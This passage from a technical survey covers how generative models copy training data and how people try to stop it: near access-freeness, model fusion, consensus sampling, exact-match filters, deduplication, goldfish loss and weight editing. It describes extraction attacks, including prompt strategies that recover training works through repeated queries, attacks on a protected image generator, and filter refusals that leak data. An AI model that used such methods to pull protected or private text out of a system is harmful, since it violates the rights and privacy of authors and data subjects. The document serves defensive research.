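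γ-novelty does not distinguish a quotation that a user requested from a song lyric that the user believes is new. With γ = 0.99, up to ten million of a billion distinct outputs could be copies. The rule also ignores how often the generator produces each string. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, point out a related problem with error rates: a generator can keep its rate low by repeating correct outputs often, even if a large share of its distinct outputs are invalid.

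### When a new valid string is hard to compute

Most of these results place no limit on how many examples or how much computing time the generator can use. If two candidate languages share exactly a million strings, an adversary can show those first, and the generator cannot know which language is the correct one until the next example. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) found that the number of examples needed is infeasibly large even for regular and context-free languages, two standard classes in computer science. For pairs of context-free languages with finitely many strings in common, no algorithm can calculate an upper limit on how many they share.

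Even with plenty of examples, finding a new valid string may take too long. De, Diakonikolas and Servedio (2012) proved this using digital signatures in *Inverse problems in approximate uniform generation*. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key. Let the language be the set of all correctly signed messages. A generator can easily repeat a signed message from its training data or attach an invalid signature to a new message. To produce a new valid string, it would have to forge a signature, which a secure scheme makes practically impossible.

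Risteski and Vuong (2026), in *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models*, built the same obstacle into Ising models, which physicists use to describe many interacting two-way switches. They assume that computational Diffie–Hellman, a standard cryptographic problem, is hard. Under that assumption, any efficient learner's output almost certainly either matches the training data after a simple transformation or falls in a set that the true distribution almost never produces. This holds even if the learner knows the model's exact parameters. Because of the transformation, the matches include outputs that differ from every training example but encode the same signed message as a training example.

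A generator can face this obstacle even if it can quickly find a candidate that fits the data and sample from any candidate it chooses. In *PAC Learning to Sample*, Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026) prove this under another assumption about signatures. In their model the output distribution must be close to uniform over the whole language, so copying a small sample does not count as success. They also show that efficient generation becomes possible if the generator can sample from the strings that several candidates share and the candidates are easy to learn in a standard restricted model.

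Simpler languages can also be hard. In *Polynomial-Time Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, Jimenez, Kozachinskiy and Opazo (2026) allow a generator a number of mistakes polynomial in the string length n. In one family that can be generated within this limit, each language consists of the n-bit strings with an even number of ones in some hidden set of positions. Adding three examples bit by bit, without carrying, always gives a valid string. For example, 000, 101 and 010 all have an even number of ones in positions 1 and 3, and so does their sum, 111. The generator risks a mistake only when such sums yield no new string, which happens at most n times.

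By contrast, under the strong RSA assumption, no polynomial-time generator succeeds for rules such as "bit 3 is 1, or bit 7 is 0, or bit 12 is 1". Random guessing would do well at first, because seven in eight random strings satisfy such a rule, but it is hard to keep the total number of mistakes small as the examples use up the language.

### How far these models are from neural networks

Chatbots regularly write new, fluent sentences, so the hard cases above show only that no efficient method works for every language. Those cases depend on cryptography or on an adversary that presents the training data in the worst order, whereas developers usually shuffle their data.

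The positive results are further from practice because their algorithms have a list of candidate languages and can check whether a string belongs to each one. A neural network has no such list, and no one can write one for English, where many sentences are neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid. Ordinary training also has no rule against repeating an example, so the novelty guarantees do not apply to a trained network. The impossibility results do apply to networks, since they hold for every algorithm of the stated kind, but only for the sources and lists in the proofs.

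All these definitions of novelty, apart from Risteski and Vuong's transformation, compare whole strings exactly, so a near copy counts as new.

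## Near access-freeness: staying close to a model that never saw the work

Ordinary training does not guarantee novelty, but a trained model can still satisfy near access-freeness, a guarantee Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. It compares the model with a second one that never saw a particular work. The first model may have trained on the work, as long as its outputs are not much more probable than under the second.

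The idea comes from copyright law, under which two poets who independently write the same poem have not copied each other. A model trained without a long poem would almost never produce it, so another model that is at most slightly more likely to produce it will almost never do so either.

### The definition and the bound

For each protected work C, choose a "safe" model trained without access to C. Let safe_C(y | x) be the probability that this model gives output y to prompt x. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every protected work C, every prompt x and every output y,

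$$p(y\mid x)\;\le\;2^{k}\,\mathrm{safe}_C(y\mid x)$$

The smallest k that satisfies this for a given prompt and work is the maximum divergence between the two output distributions, in bits. Adding up the inequality over all outputs in a set E gives

$$p(E\mid x)\;\le\;2^{k}\,\mathrm{safe}_C(E\mid x)$$

The set E can be just the work itself, all its near-verbatim copies, or everything a court would consider substantially similar. If the safe model copies a passage with probability 10⁻²¹ and k is 10, the other model copies it with probability at most about 10⁻¹⁸.

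Unlike differential privacy, near access-freeness restricts only the answer to each prompt, not the trained model. Vyas and colleagues define a work as roughly the size of one output, such as a single picture. They do not treat an artist's collected pictures as one work, because copyright does not protect style.

### Combining two models trained on different halves

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be far too expensive. Vyas and colleagues get by with two models:

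1. Split the training data into two halves so that each protected work falls in only one of them.
2. Train model q₁ on the first half and q₂ on the second. One of the two has never seen any given work, so it can serve as the safe model for that work.
3. For each prompt, sample outputs in proportion to the smaller of their two probabilities.

The combined model is therefore

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\min\{q_1(y\mid x),\,q_2(y\mid x)\}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \min\{q_1(y\mid x),\,q_2(y\mid x)\}$$

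The smaller probability is at most q₁ and q₂, so p is at most 1/Z times either one. This gives k = log₂(1/Z). Z measures how much the two models overlap, and is 1 if they agree exactly and 0 if they have no output in common.

Suppose there are only three possible outputs, and q₁ has memorised one of them:

| Output | q₁ | q₂ | Smaller of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the work | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
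| a | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.599 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.499 | 0.2 | 0.399 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.501 | 1 |

The chance of a copy falls from 50% to about 0.2%. Since Z = 0.501, k is log₂(1/0.501), or almost exactly one bit. The model that never saw the work produces it with probability 0.001, and the combined model roughly doubles that probability, which is the largest increase possible under a one-bit bound.

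One way to sample from the combined model is to draw an output from q₁ and keep it with probability q₂/q₁, or always if q₂ is larger. If the program rejects the output, it draws again. Here it draws the copy half the time but keeps only one in 500 of those draws, and it always keeps a and b. An answer takes 1/Z draws on average, or 2ᵏ, which is two draws when k is one bit and about a billion when k is 30 bits.

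Vyas and colleagues also give a version that uses the geometric mean, √(q₁q₂), and limits the average of the log-ratio instead of its maximum. In the same example, this version produces the copy 3.1% of the time, 31 times as often as q₂ does, even though its average divergence from either model is at most 0.81 bits, which looks better than one bit. The average can stay small while one rare output becomes much more likely. To bound copying using the average, they have to assume that the log-ratio is close to its average for nearly all outputs.

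A third version, called CP-k, starts from a model trained on all the data and rejects any output whose probability under this model is more than 2ᵏ times its probability under either of the models trained on half the data. If it keeps a fraction ν of the outputs, the guarantee is k + log₂(1/ν) bits. Vyas and colleagues tested it on a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, to which they had added many copies of two pictures, one picture in each half. Without protection, the model reproduced both. With a threshold of 500 bits, the procedure rejected 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 accepted pictures was a copy.

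A guarantee of 500 bits can still be meaningful for pictures. Vyas and colleagues estimate that a safe model would generate a given picture of this size with probability about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so the guarantee still keeps the probability of an exact copy below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. But a picture has an enormous number of versions that look the same to a person, and the estimate does not cover their total probability.

### Budgets that add up over tokens

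Two language models seldom assign similar probabilities to the same long answer, so combining them over whole answers can take far too many draws. Vyas and colleagues therefore combined the models one token at a time. If the combined model is within kₜ bits at each token t, it is within k₁ + k₂ + … bits over the whole text.

This can undo the protection entirely. Suppose q₁ has memorised a fifty-token passage and gives each correct token a probability of 0.9999, leaving 0.0001 for one alternative. Suppose q₂ gives the correct token 0.1 and the alternative 0.9, whatever came before. The combined model takes the smaller probability for each option, 0.1 and 0.0001, and rescales the two to sum to 1, so the correct token gets 0.1/0.1001, or 99.9%. It therefore reproduces the whole passage about 95% of the time, although q₂ would do so with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Each token adds only 3.3 bits of divergence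 from q₂, but over fifty tokens this adds up to 166 bits, which accounts for the increase from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 95%.

The model q₁ gives the memorised token almost all the probability, so the smaller of the two probabilities for any other token is close to zero. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one then makes the memorised token likely again. Applying the same rule to all fifty tokens at once would lower the probability of copying the passage to about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, but the program would need about 3 × 10³⁰ draws to produce one answer.

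In the experiment by Vyas and colleagues, which used models with 350 million parameters, the average k per token was 7% of the average entropy per token. They argue that if the ratio stayed near that level, the chance of copying would fall exponentially with the length of the passage. But the two models are especially likely to disagree on a memorised passage, so the average over ordinary text is weak evidence of how large k is there.

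### When the safe model is not safe

If a work is in both halves, both models may have memorised it. Suppose q₁ and q₂ both give the copy a probability of 0.5, output a 0.3 and output b 0.2. The combined model is then identical to each of them, so k = 0, the best possible value, even though half the outputs are copies. The inequality still holds, but neither model is safe for that work.

If each work occurs in at most m training examples, Vyas and colleagues split the data into m + 1 parts, so at least one part lacks the work. For ten examples, this requires eleven models, each trained on about an eleventh of the data, and their output distributions may overlap very little. Another option is to group the data by author or subject so related works stay together. Neither option is realistic for a character who appears in thousands of pictures.

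The safe model may also copy a work because of the prompt. If a user pastes in a poem and asks the model to print it, a model that never saw the poem will do so with probability close to one, and multiplying that probability by 2ᵏ gives no useful limit. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, since nobody would blame a word processor for text that a user pasted into it.

The legal reasoning behind the definition is weaker than the mathematics. Cohen cites an objection by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that someone who copied a work cannot defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees, and concludes that near access-freeness protects users only to the extent that it makes similar outputs unlikely.

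### How a near access-free model can copy word for word

In the combined model, k depends on the prompt, so it can be low on most prompts and very high on others. Cohen uses this to prove that the construction can reproduce a work verbatim. The proof, based on an observation by Thomas Steinke, uses a contrived training algorithm that trains an ordinary model and also stores each training work under a description of its ideas. If a prompt matches a description, the model returns the stored work. Otherwise, it answers normally.

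Cohen's example is Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*, which the prompt describes as advice in rhyme about getting through life. Suppose only the first half of the data contains the book. Then q₁ returns it with probability 1, while q₂ might give it a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The smaller of the two probabilities is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for the book and zero for everything else, so after rescaling the book has probability 1, even though the user supplied only ideas, which copyright does not protect. The guarantee for this prompt holds, but at about 3,300 bits it is too weak to be useful.

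Fixing k for all prompts is not enough either, because the k bits allowed for each prompt also add up across prompts. Cohen takes a safe model that answers every prompt with random bits. With k = 8, another model can answer the prompt "1" with the first eight bits of the training data, "2" with the next eight, and so on. The safe model would produce the same eight bits with probability 2⁻⁸, so the second model is 8-near access-free. But a user who sends enough prompts recovers the entire training set.

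Even a tiny k allows this. With k = 0.1, the model can answer with a single bit that is correct 53.6% of the time. If the user repeats each prompt and takes the majority answer, a standard bound shows that about 5,500 repetitions per bit are enough to recover a 2,000-character page with 99% probability, or about 89 million repetitions in total. Cohen notes that realistic outputs could hide the same signal if the model were slightly more likely to produce those with a particular hash value, a number computed from the text.

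These models are artificial, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may protect users in many natural settings. Some experiments also point to practical weaknesses, including an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi (2024), reviewed by Cohen, on an image generator protected by a variant of CP-k. Single outputs were copies 0.40% of the time when the prompt was the target picture's original caption, and 8.52% of the time with specially written prompts. The attackers raised these rates to 13.64% and 77.36% by generating many outputs and keeping the one most similar to the target. Choosing the most similar output requires already having the target, so the single-output rates are more relevant to accidental copying. The variant kept a fixed share of outputs instead of using a fixed threshold, so the original theorem does not directly apply to it.

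Saha, Huang and colleagues proved in *The Access–Similarity Lens* that for any fixed k above zero, some near access-free models let an attacker reconstruct a specific work with near certainty. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attacked them with and without protection. CP-k reduced the success of reconstruction only marginally, even with stricter thresholds, whereas differentially private training reduced it substantially. CP-k also did little to stop an attacker from telling whether a model had trained on a work, though near access-freeness was never meant to prevent this.

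### Blameless users and the clean room

Cohen proposes that any definition of copyright protection should at least exclude "tainted" training algorithms. A training algorithm is tainted if one fixed strategy, given only the ideas of a work in the training set, produces a copy of some training work with probability above 99% for every training set. A single strategy cannot contain the wording of every possible work, so the wording must come from the model. Near access-freeness does not meet this requirement, because both of Cohen's constructions satisfy it but are tainted.

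No definition can protect every user, since anyone can type out a novel from memory. Cohen therefore limits the guarantee to blameless users and bounds the probability that such a user's finished work is a copy, after any number of prompts and any amount of editing. To define blamelessness, Cohen borrows from clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description of the original without seeing it. The definition has three parts:

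1. For a protected work c, imagine removing c and everything derived from it from the training data, and training the model again.
2. Imagine the same user working with that model. The user is β-blameless if, for every choice of c, the result has a probability of at most β of being substantially similar to c or to any other protected work that the data neither contain nor derive from.
3. A training algorithm is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user of the real model has a probability of at most κ of copying any protected work.

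A user who asks for rhyming advice is probably blameless, but one who pastes in a poem and asks for it back is not, because they would copy it in the clean room too. Cohen proves that a tainted algorithm cannot be clean, under mild assumptions about how many ways an idea can be expressed.

Differentially private training meets the definition if the dataset is golden, with at most one item derived from any protected work. A β-blameless user then copies a given work with probability of at most e^ε β + δ. Adding this up over the N protected works that the dataset draws on, and adding β for all other works, gives

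$$\kappa=(e^{\varepsilon}N+1)\,\beta+N\delta$$

The number of prompts does not appear in the formula, because everything the user does with the trained model is post-processing.

Cohen considers ε = 5 and N = 200,000. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 10% risk of copying, while a best-selling novelist might accept only one in a billion. If δ is negligible, the formula requires a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ for the toast and 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the novel. (Cohen gives 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, which are too large to satisfy the formula.) Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, which might be enough for the toast but not for the novel. With VaultGemma's δ, Nδ alone would be about 0.00002, far above the novelist's limit.

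The factor N is probably too pessimistic. A realistic picture of a bird will never resemble the Cat in the Hat, so a tighter bound could count only works with ideas similar to the user's. A more basic problem is that nobody, including the user, can check whether the user is blameless. Cohen assumes that careful people can be blameless, on the grounds that they already manage to avoid copying works they know well.

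### Taking the text so far into account

Other researchers have kept the two half-trained models and looked for a better way to combine them. Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, attribute the failure of the token-by-token method to its disregard for the text already written. Their method, CP-Fuse, chooses each next-token distribution p to minimise the larger of two quantities, one for each model qᵢ:

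$$\log\frac{P(\text{text so far})}{q_i(\text{text so far})}+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_i)$$

P is the combined model's probability for the text so far, and KL is the average divergence for the next token. The solution is a weighted geometric mean of q₁ and q₂, with weights that change from token to token. If the text so far is much more likely under q₁ than under q₂, the method shifts weight to q₂, if necessary until q₁ has zero weight.

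In the fifty-token example, CP-Fuse picks the first memorised token with probability 80%. If it has followed the passage so far, the probability falls to 60% for the second token, 39% for the third, 19% for the fourth and 10% from the fifth on, the same as under q₂. The chance of reproducing the whole passage is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁸, compared with 95% for the method that ignores the preceding text.

To test CP-Fuse, Abad and colleagues fine-tuned models on two separate sets of 3,000 examples, making 50 passes over each so that the models memorised them. They prompted the models with the beginnings of examples. For examples from the first set, the table gives the average length, in characters, of the exact matches above the 95th percentile.

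| Model | Python code | Mathematics abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on these examples | 1,470 | 1,398 | 1,316 |
| Token-by-token geometric mean | 273 | 342 | 37 |
| CP-Fuse | 70 | 56 | 28 |
| Trained only on the other set | 43 | 42 | 26 |

CP-Fuse came close to the model that had never seen the examples, and longer excerpts in the prompt barely increased exact copying. Its output showed little sign of lost quality. CP-Fuse solved 47% of a set of programming problems, compared with 43% and 42% for the two original models, and its stories scored the same for fluency.

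Every example was in only one of the two sets, so the experiment does not show what happens when both models have memorised the same text. Abad and colleagues prove only that CP-Fuse balances the two models in this way, which does not by itself quantify the chance of copying.

### Abstaining when the models disagree

On Cohen's prompt about the Dr. Seuss book, the two models have almost no overlap, but the original construction still has to answer. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, allow the system to give no answer. They designed their method for harms that nobody can detect in a finished output, such as hidden messages. It takes several models, of which s are assumed to be safe, without knowing which:

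1. Pick one of the models at random and draw a complete output from it.
2. Calculate the probability of that output under every model. Accept it with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all of them.
3. If the output is rejected, start again. After R rounds without an accepted output, abstain.

The method draws an output y with its average probability over all the models, so that average cancels. The probability of drawing and accepting y in each round is then the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it. Therefore, for any set of unwanted outputs, the risk over R rounds is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

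With two half-trained models and s = 1, each round produces y with probability min{q₁, q₂}, as in the method of Vyas and colleagues. In the example with three outputs and R = 5, the system abstains 3% of the time and copies the work 0.19% of the time, within the limit of 5 × 0.001, or 0.5%. It would almost certainly abstain on the Dr. Seuss prompt. The fixed number of rounds limits k to log₂ R, or 2.3 bits, for every prompt. This rules out Cohen's first counterexample but not the second, and Kalai and colleagues warn that information can still leak over repeated calls.

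Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random gives a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned such a picture, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. But the other two sources were the same image model, so they overlapped perfectly. The overlap between independently trained language models may shrink exponentially with the length of the text, and the system would then nearly always abstain. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap for short, constrained answers such as chemical formulas or yes-or-no decisions.

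### Anchoring a model to permitted text

Splitting the data requires training new models. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs an existing "risky" language model with a small "safe" one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the method picks the distribution closest to the risky model among those whose average divergence from the safe model is within a budget. The result is again a weighted geometric mean, which gives more weight to the safe model where the two disagree strongly.

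The total budget is the allowance per token times the maximum length, and when the models agree on a token, the unused allowance carries over to later tokens. The method also reduces the budget in advance if the prompt looks memorised, because copying tended to start early in an output. The reduction is the average of the five largest log-ratios between the two models on the prompt's tokens, so the opening of a famous novel reduces the budget much more than an ordinary request does.

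He and colleagues measured copying from 16 novels with six pairs of models. For each method, they looked at settings that removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between the risky and the safe model. The table shows the best results among those settings for Llama 3.1 70B paired with TinyComma, a safe model with 1.8 billion parameters.

| Method | Share of factual claims supported | Fluency (out of 5) |
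|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.2 |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.8 |
| Anchored decoding | 0.53 | 4.0 |

TokenSwap takes the probabilities of common words from the small model and those of all other words from the large one. The comparison puts CP-Fuse at a disadvantage because it is meant for two equally capable models trained on different protected works. Anchored decoding slowed the large model by only about 10%.

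The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results, because it limits only the average divergence from the safe model. Suppose the safe model gives a passage a probability of 10⁻²¹. A model that outputs the passage 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the safe model has an average divergence of only 6.5 bits, although it has made the passage 10²⁰ times as likely. He and colleagues tried budgets from 0.1 to 20 per token for outputs of up to 200 tokens, which gives a total of 20 to 4,000 for a 200-token output. A total of 20 bits would permit the passage about 30% of the time, and 70 bits would permit it every time. The low rates of copying in the experiments are therefore evidence about the models and prompts tested, and do not follow from the theorem.

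He and colleagues also describe a version that limits the maximum divergence, which gave a better trade-off for fluency but a worse one for factual accuracy. A per-token budget is still useful only if it is smaller than the passage's average number of bits per token under the safe model. A fifty-token passage with probability 10⁻²¹ under that model averages about 1.4 bits per token. A budget of one bit per token would limit the chance of copying it to about one in a million, but a budget of 1.4 bits would set no limit.

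The guarantee also depends on the safe model's training data not containing the work in any form. Open licences do not ensure this. Cohen points out that a model can learn protected expression from a licensed parody or adaptation and then copy the original without a licence.

*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) avoids a guarantee that weakens with each token by drawing n complete answers from the safe model and using any rule to choose one. The chosen answer can be a copy only if at least one of the n draws is, so the probability of copying is at most n times the safe model's. The guarantee is therefore log₂ n bits however long the answer is, or 6 bits for 64 draws. In tests with the same guarantee for whole outputs, choosing the best of 64 did better than CP-k. However, every candidate comes from the safe model, which is the weaker one, so the method can never give an answer that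 this model would not have written. For works on a known list, the paper found that checking outputs for matching runs of words was more efficient.

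## Output filters and changes to training

An operator who still has the training data can compare a model's output with it, token by token, and block exact matches. This filter works for any model, however much it has memorised, because it removes every stored passage from the set of possible outputs. Developers can also delete duplicates before training, change the training objective or edit the finished model. These changes can make copying much rarer, but the evidence for them comes from tests rather than proofs.

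### Checking every token

The designer of a filter chooses a length n and stores every run of n consecutive tokens in the training data. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built one with n = 10. It adds a check to ordinary generation:

1. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the decoding rule picks a candidate.
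2. The program looks up the run formed by the candidate and the n − 1 tokens before it.
3. If that run is in the store, the program sets the candidate's probability to zero and picks another token. Otherwise it adds the candidate to the text.

Suppose each word is a token, n is 5, and the store contains "for thousands of immigrant drivers" from the *New York Times* taxi article. After writing "for thousands of immigrant", the model cannot continue with "drivers".

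This check keeps every stored run out of the output. Before adding a token, the program looks up the run that the token would complete, and rejects the token if that run is stored. This holds for every prompt and any number of attempts, even if the model gives each token of the passage a probability of 0.99.

A simpler filter checks the answer once it is complete and rejects it if it contains a match. But if the model assigns a very high probability to a memorised passage, it may produce that passage on every attempt and never give an acceptable answer.

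### Storing a trillion runs

A large corpus contains trillions of runs, so the program needs a compact way to look them up. Ippolito and colleagues used a Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970. It has a row of m bits, all zero at first, and k hash functions, each of which maps a run to a position in the row. To store a run, the program sets the bits at its k positions to one. To look up a run, it checks whether all k of its bits are one. Bits never go back to zero, so a lookup finds every stored run.

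The filter also flags some runs that aren't in the store. Suppose it uses two hash functions, and one stored run has set bits 2 and 7 while another has set bits 4 and 9. A new run that hashes to positions 2 and 9 will be flagged because both bits are already set.

After the program has stored N runs, a given bit is still zero with probability of about e^(−kN/m). The chance that a new run finds all its k bits set is therefore about

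$$\left(1-e^{-kN/m}\right)^{k}$$

With 10 bits per run and 7 hash functions, the false-alarm rate is (1 − e^(−0.7))⁷ = 0.503⁷, or about 0.8%. A trillion runs need 10 trillion bits, which is 1.25 terabytes. Storing the runs themselves, at two bytes per token and ten tokens per run, would take 16 times as much space. With 20 bits per run and 14 hash functions, the false-alarm rate falls to about one in 15,000.

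At a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would have about eight false alarms. The model can usually use another suitable word, but not if the blocked token is the last digit of a date. The hash functions are fixed, so the same false alarm occurs for every user, and the system can never give that date in that exact wording.

The filter also blocks genuine matches that nobody would consider copying, such as the names of laws. Ippolito and colleagues ran the reference answers from several standard tests through their filter. More than 86% of the reference summaries of scientific papers and of bills in the US Congress contained at least one ten-token run that the filter would block. In a Russian test, 43% of ten-token runs matched. The vocabulary was designed for English and splits Russian words into many tokens, so ten tokens cover very little text. Requiring a longer match would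 block fewer ordinary phrases but let longer copies through.

### What gets past an exact filter

The guarantee covers only the runs that the operator stores. Ippolito and colleagues stored only runs that occurred at least ten times in the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text. Leaving out rarer runs reduced the filter from 40.5 gigabytes to 1.6. The filter cut the number of training passages that a six-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model reproduced word for word from more than 12,000 to four, all of which were too rare to be stored. It hardly slowed generation, since one processor core could do 10,000 look-ups in 50 milliseconds.

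Exact matching misses copies with slight changes. With n = 10, a fifty-token passage can pass the filter if every tenth token is different. With only five changes, it still counts as a near-verbatim copy under the five-edit tolerance that Cooper and colleagues used for *The Da Vinci Code*. Ippolito and colleagues found that models often made such changes unprompted, for example in spelling or punctuation. The average similarity between the filtered outputs and the original passages was still about 0.6, where 1 means identical.

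A filter that compares tokens can miss even identical text. With most vocabularies, the same word can be encoded as one token or as a series of fragments, and the filter treats these as different sequences. Comparing characters avoids this.

### Filters in commercial products

GitHub checks the suggestions of its programming assistant, Copilot, against an index of all public repositories on its site. It compares each suggestion, together with the surrounding code, in stretches of about 150 characters. Users can block matching suggestions, or allow them and see where the code came from and any licence GitHub detects. Some Copilot products do not support blocking and only show the references. GitHub says that matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. The check can miss recent code because GitHub refreshes the index every few months, and it does not cover private repositories or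 code published elsewhere.

Microsoft offers a similar check to companies that build products on language models. It flags output containing more than 11 words of a song's lyrics or more than 200 characters of a news article. For general web content, it covers only the health site webmd.com. Microsoft warns that the check will not detect code added to GitHub after 6 April 2023, when its code index ends.

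Google's models can stop in the middle of an answer and return the code "RECITATION", which Google Cloud says means the response was flagged for "unauthorized citations". In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, a developer, Halas, complained that the check blocked a translation of the developer's own website, and was told in a reply that there was no way around it. For program code, Google promises in *Generative Code Assistance* to provide a citation when the output quotes a web page at length.

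GitHub and Microsoft compare outputs with an index of selected material, which may differ from the model's training data, so their products lack the guarantee of a complete exact-match filter. For example, a memorised novel could pass a check that covers only lyrics, news, recipes and one health site. Neither company states how often its check misses a copy.

### What a refusal reveals

A filter can leak the data it is supposed to protect, as can a generator that skips its training examples. If a system avoids an obvious continuation, that continuation was probably in the protected data. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that refusals can expose private text even if the model never memorised it. They also used Copilot's filter to estimate that the model's training data ended in October 2021.

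Differentially private training does not prevent an output filter's refusals from revealing training data, because its guarantee does not cover a filter that consults that data again. An operator can reduce the harm by storing only text that is already public in the filter, but refusals may still reveal which public texts the developer used.

### Removing duplicates before training

Extra copies of a passage make a model more likely to memorise it, so most developers of large models remove duplicates from their data. Exact methods look for identical items, or for identical runs of tokens in different documents. Approximate methods also find items whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Debenedetti and colleagues note that some developers keep one copy of each duplicated item, while others delete every copy.

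Deduplication protects against privacy attacks, apparently with little loss of model quality. Debenedetti and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Lee and others titled *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. But deduplication leaves much memorisation in place. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) examined Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. Of the sequences memorised by the model with 6.9 billion parameters, 94% still occurred at least once in every five million training examples, or at least 30 times in a training run of 150 million examples.

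Deduplication therefore missed many repeats, and the other 6% of memorised sequences were rarer still. If a developer keeps one copy of a passage, the model may still memorise it. Deleting every copy would work only if the program found them all, including those that differ slightly.

Deduplication can also weaken a differential privacy guarantee, because one example may determine whether many others are deleted. Debenedetti and colleagues chose one picture from CIFAR-10 and added 256 pictures that were similar to it but not to each other. The deduplication program removed the added pictures only when the original was in the dataset, so taking out that one picture beforehand changed 256 examples in the training data. When the usual calculation gave ε = 1, the true value for the whole system was at least 7.5, and when it gave ε = 3, the true value was at least 22.

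Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because duplicates do more harm in practice than this side effect. But a correct privacy guarantee has to cover both deduplication and training.

### Skipping some tokens in training

The goldfish loss, which *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) tested, leaves some tokens out of the training objective. If G is the set of tokens that remain, the loss on a passage is

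$$-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The model uses the skipped tokens as context for later ones, but it is never trained to predict them. A hash of the preceding tokens determines which ones to skip, so the program skips the same tokens each time the passage appears. If it chose new tokens to skip each time, a model trained on the passage often enough would eventually learn all of it.

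When the model later generates the passage, it has to guess the skipped tokens. Suppose training skips 2% of tokens, or ten in a passage of 500. A model that has memorised all the others but guesses each skipped token correctly half the time will reproduce the passage about once in 1,000 attempts.

*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compared models trained with and without the goldfish loss, using a skip rate of 2%. It measured copying with Rouge-L, the share of the original tokens that appear in the output in the same order, not necessarily consecutively. After 128 exposures to a passage, an ordinary eight-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most test passages. The goldfish models stayed below 0.4 and remained competitive on standard benchmarks.

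*Apertus* (2025) describes two Swiss language models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that used the goldfish loss throughout pretraining on 15 trillion tokens. The developers planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, up to 128 times each. Given 500 tokens of a passage, the larger model scored about 0.18 on the next 500, whether it had seen the passage 128 times or never. Greedy decoding often produced repetitive text, which could have kept the scores low regardless of memorisation, but top-p sampling produced varied text and almost the same scores.

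The method failed, with a score of at least 0.7, on 22 of the 10,672 Gutenberg passages. All 22 came from famous texts, such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution, which also appear many times on the web with different line breaks or spacing. The hash depends on the previous 50 tokens, so one extra line break changes which of the next tokens the program skips. The model can then learn from one version the tokens skipped in another. If the skips in two versions were independent, training would skip only 0.04% of tokens in both, or an average of 0.2 tokens in a 500-token passage.

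Short passages can go unprotected even without a second version. If the skipped tokens are spread as if at random, about 36% of fifty-token passages contain none (0.98⁵⁰), so the goldfish loss does not directly protect those passages. A skipped token may also be easy to guess from grammar. A low average score therefore does not show that any particular passage is safe.

The cost in quality may be higher in fine-tuning. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) compared three methods, with results averaged over several models:

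| Method | Text memorised | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty based on runs of tokens | 5.45% | 4.95% |
| Goldfish loss | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| Stopping training early | 8.29% | 7.80% |

### Editing the weights

A developer who discovers that a finished model has memorised a passage can try to edit the passage out. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this by changing the contributions of individual neurons. Each neuron contributes a fixed vector multiplied by an activation, which depends on the text so far. The method changes the vector so that it lowers the score of a chosen token in the memorised passage and alters the scores of other tokens as little as possible. Switching the neuron off would remove its whole contribution, including what it does for unrelated text.

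The vector has far fewer dimensions than there are tokens in the vocabulary, so an edit cannot change one token's score alone and achieves only a fraction of the requested change. The fraction achieved varies by token. In a version that edited the model at one position per passage, all 28 passages with a median fraction below 5% could still be recovered, compared with 43% of passages where it was at least 20%. A more effective version therefore edits the positions where the smallest edit is expected to produce the most suppression.

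Hakimi and colleagues tested this version on 634 passages for which OLMo-7B could closely reproduce the next 20 tokens. They counted a passage as recoverable if any of 21 outputs, generated with several decoding methods, came close to the original. The table compares this version with REVS, an earlier editing method that makes about 376 updates per passage.

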